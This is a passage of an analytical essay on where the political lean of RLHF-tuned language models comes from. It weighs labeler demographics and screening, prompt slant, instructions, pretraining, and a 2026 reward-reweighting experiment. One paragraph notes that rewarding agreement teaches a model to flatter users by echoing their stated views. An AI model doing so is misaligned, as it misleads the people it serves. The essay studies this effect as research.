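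A slanted prompt also doesn't necessarily produce a model with the same slant. For example, OpenAI instructed its labelers to favor an answer that rejects the premise when a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Under that rule, a hundred such prompts from people hostile to Clinton would have trained the model to contradict them. The instruction was for the final evaluation, and labelers put helpfulness first during training, but it shows that the effect of a political prompt depends on how labelers judge the answers.

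The effect of requests for one-sided writing is harder to assess. Suppose customers asked for far more essays in favor of a carbon tax than against one. Labelers who followed the user's intention would reward good essays in favor. The model might learn only to write what people ask for, or it might also become more likely to support a carbon tax when nobody has told it which side to take. The InstructGPT paper does not test which of these happens.

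In Anthropic's data, the person who asked a question could directly reward answers that agreed with them. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) notes, in discussing earlier research, that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views. But rewarding agreement mainly teaches flattery. A model that learned to agree with liberal crowdworkers might also agree with conservative users once they stated their views. To favor liberal answers when the user has revealed nothing, as in OpinionQA, it would also have to learn what kind of person is probably asking.

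OpenAI's customers did not judge answers, so their opinions could affect the model only through the wording and subjects of their prompts.

### Who the InstructGPT labelers were

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and none was 65 or over. Seventeen had at least an undergraduate degree, including seven with a master's. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian and six as White, though respondents could choose more than one.

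Only 18 survey respondents seem to have answered the question about nationality. The percentages work out to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person from each of seven other countries. OpenAI describes its labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. That is true of these respondents only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia, although people do not always live in their country of nationality.

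The published results include nothing on politics, religion or income. Even a political question would have revealed little about how the labelers compared with liberals and conservatives in a Pew poll, because only three respondents were American. A Bangladeshi labeler's views on US gun laws, for example, may not fit either category.

Santurkar and colleagues observe that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models match the labelers' demographics. The match is good for education, since nearly 90% of the labelers who answered had degrees and text-davinci-003 agreed most with educated people. The researchers add that the overall match doesn't prove their method had recovered the labelers' views, because information about the workers and data behind OpenAI's commercial models was not public.

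The results for age do not fit so well. If young labelers had passed on their generation's opinions, tuning should have moved the models closer to young people than to old ones. Older people were poorly represented in the original model, davinci, which agreed with people aged 18 to 29 more than with those 65 or over by 0.025. For the tuned model, text-davinci-003, the difference was only 0.002.

The results by race give no clear support either. Agreement with Asian Americans was higher than with White Americans by 0.008 for davinci and 0.009 for text-davinci-003. But Asian Americans in a US poll may have little in common politically with contractors in Manila or Dhaka, so race is a weaker test than age.

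The screening of labelers may have mattered more than their demographics. OpenAI gave applicants examples of text that might be sensitive, including political text, and measured how often they flagged the same items as its researchers. It aimed for at least 75% agreement on this task and on ranking answers. It also rated the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts, with a target of 6 out of 7. People whose views on offensive speech differed sharply from the researchers' would have been less likely to pass, which could have narrowed the range of political views among labelers without anyone asking how they voted.

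### Why the test on held-out labelers says little about politics

OpenAI's reward models were only slightly less accurate on labelers left out of training (69.6%, against 72.4%). This small gap does not establish that the labelers' identity hardly mattered, because each left-out group contained only about eight people, who had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions as everyone else. The test shows that the reward models did not merely memorize a few people's tastes, but not how well they would predict the choices of retired Americans or devout Catholics.

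Accuracy over all prompts would also miss even extreme political disagreement. Imagine a new population that agrees with the labelers on everything except requests for opinions, where it always prefers the opposite answer. If accuracy on opinion requests started at 70%, it would drop to 30%. Because these requests make up only 7.7% of the prompts, overall accuracy would fall by

$$0.077 \times 40 = 3.1 \text{ points}$$

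The actual difference between training labelers and left-out labelers was 2.8 points. A complete reversal of opinions would therefore change the test result by about as much as switching from one group of OpenAI's labelers to another. Measuring accuracy separately on opinion requests, with judges from different political groups, would be much more informative.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired separate labelers from the same two companies without screening them. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. Their preference is better evidence that the improvement was real, since they had not been chosen for agreeing with the researchers. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions, and people of any political views would probably prefer a model that did.

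### Instructions and pretraining as other causes

Labelers followed detailed instructions from OpenAI's researchers rather than simply choosing the answers they liked. The researchers also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Labelers had to favor answers that treated people kindly and did not denigrate particular groups, and to mark down conspiracy theories. These rules are not partisan, and many conservatives would support them.

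Such rules might still affect political answers. OpinionQA has 62 questions on discrimination and 165 on gender and sexuality, though some may be counted under both. A model trained to avoid belittling any group may be more likely to give the answer that discrimination is a serious problem, which is also more common among liberals. In that case, conservative labelers who followed the instructions could have produced some of the same lean. This mechanism is a guess, since nobody retrained InstructGPT with different instructions to test it.

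Pretraining also matters, because tuning starts with a model that already favors some answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that the untuned models agreed most with moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, and they suggest that similar groups wrote the internet text the models learned from. Tuning may then bring out one part of what a model has learned. If educated people write more of the careful, polite, well-organized answers on the internet, rewarding that style could make the model's opinions more like theirs, even if no prompt or labeler expressed a political view.

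This explanation fits the results for education and the shift in AI21's tuned model. It would also help explain why text-ada-001, with only 350 million parameters, moved just 0.007 in the liberal direction, since a model that small may have learned less about which opinions go with which style. But differences in training could also explain the small shift. Researchers could test the explanation by rewarding only style on nonpolitical prompts, then running OpinionQA again.

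### Changing the reward while keeping the prompts

The 2026 experiment by Gaebler and colleagues comes closer to separating these causes. They used three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. They turned the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, a long document on how the assistant should behave, into 329 criteria. One criterion might measure whether an answer overstates its certainty, and another how much it argues for liberal positions.

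A language model scored answers on 89 of these criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers estimated the initial weights from the models' own rankings of answers, guided by the constitution. They then raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount.

The political test used around 2,000 generated questions on 25 US topics, with left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral framing. For each training prompt, the model was trained to imitate the answer with the highest reward from a fixed set of candidates. The prompts, candidates and training procedure stayed the same, so any difference between the trained models had to come from the reward.

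All three models became more conservative as the weight increased. The change also appeared on political topics that the researchers had left out of training. In this experiment and a second one on helpfulness, the range of behavior was comparable to that of existing models and sometimes wider. An OpenAI model rated the political lean of each answer by predicting whether liberal or conservative Americans would like it more, so the exact positions depend on how that model predicts the two groups' preferences.

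The experiment shows that what a developer rewards can substantially shift a model's politics, even if the prompts stay the same. It also makes it more plausible that a small set of political judgments could affect answers on other political subjects. But this part of the experiment's training used only political questions, whereas InstructGPT's data contained few of them, so the effect in 2022 could have been much weaker.

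In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues trained reward models on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias. When the researchers limited the reward to their explicit criteria, much less of the bias reached the trained model. This supports the idea that judges' biases can pass into an assistant, although the bias here was artificial.

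Neither experiment varies who wrote the prompts. The political one could be adapted to approximate this, because its questions already have different framings. Researchers could train one model only on left-leaning questions and another only on right-leaning ones, using the same reward for both. A difference in their answers to neutral questions would be evidence that slanted prompts alone can change a model's politics. A test of the actual writers would need prompts from groups such as API customers, crowdworkers and ordinary users, with one panel judging all the answers under the same instructions. OpinionQA and the comparisons of Anthropic's models before and after RLHF do not have this design, so they can show a political lean but not that the prompt writers caused it.
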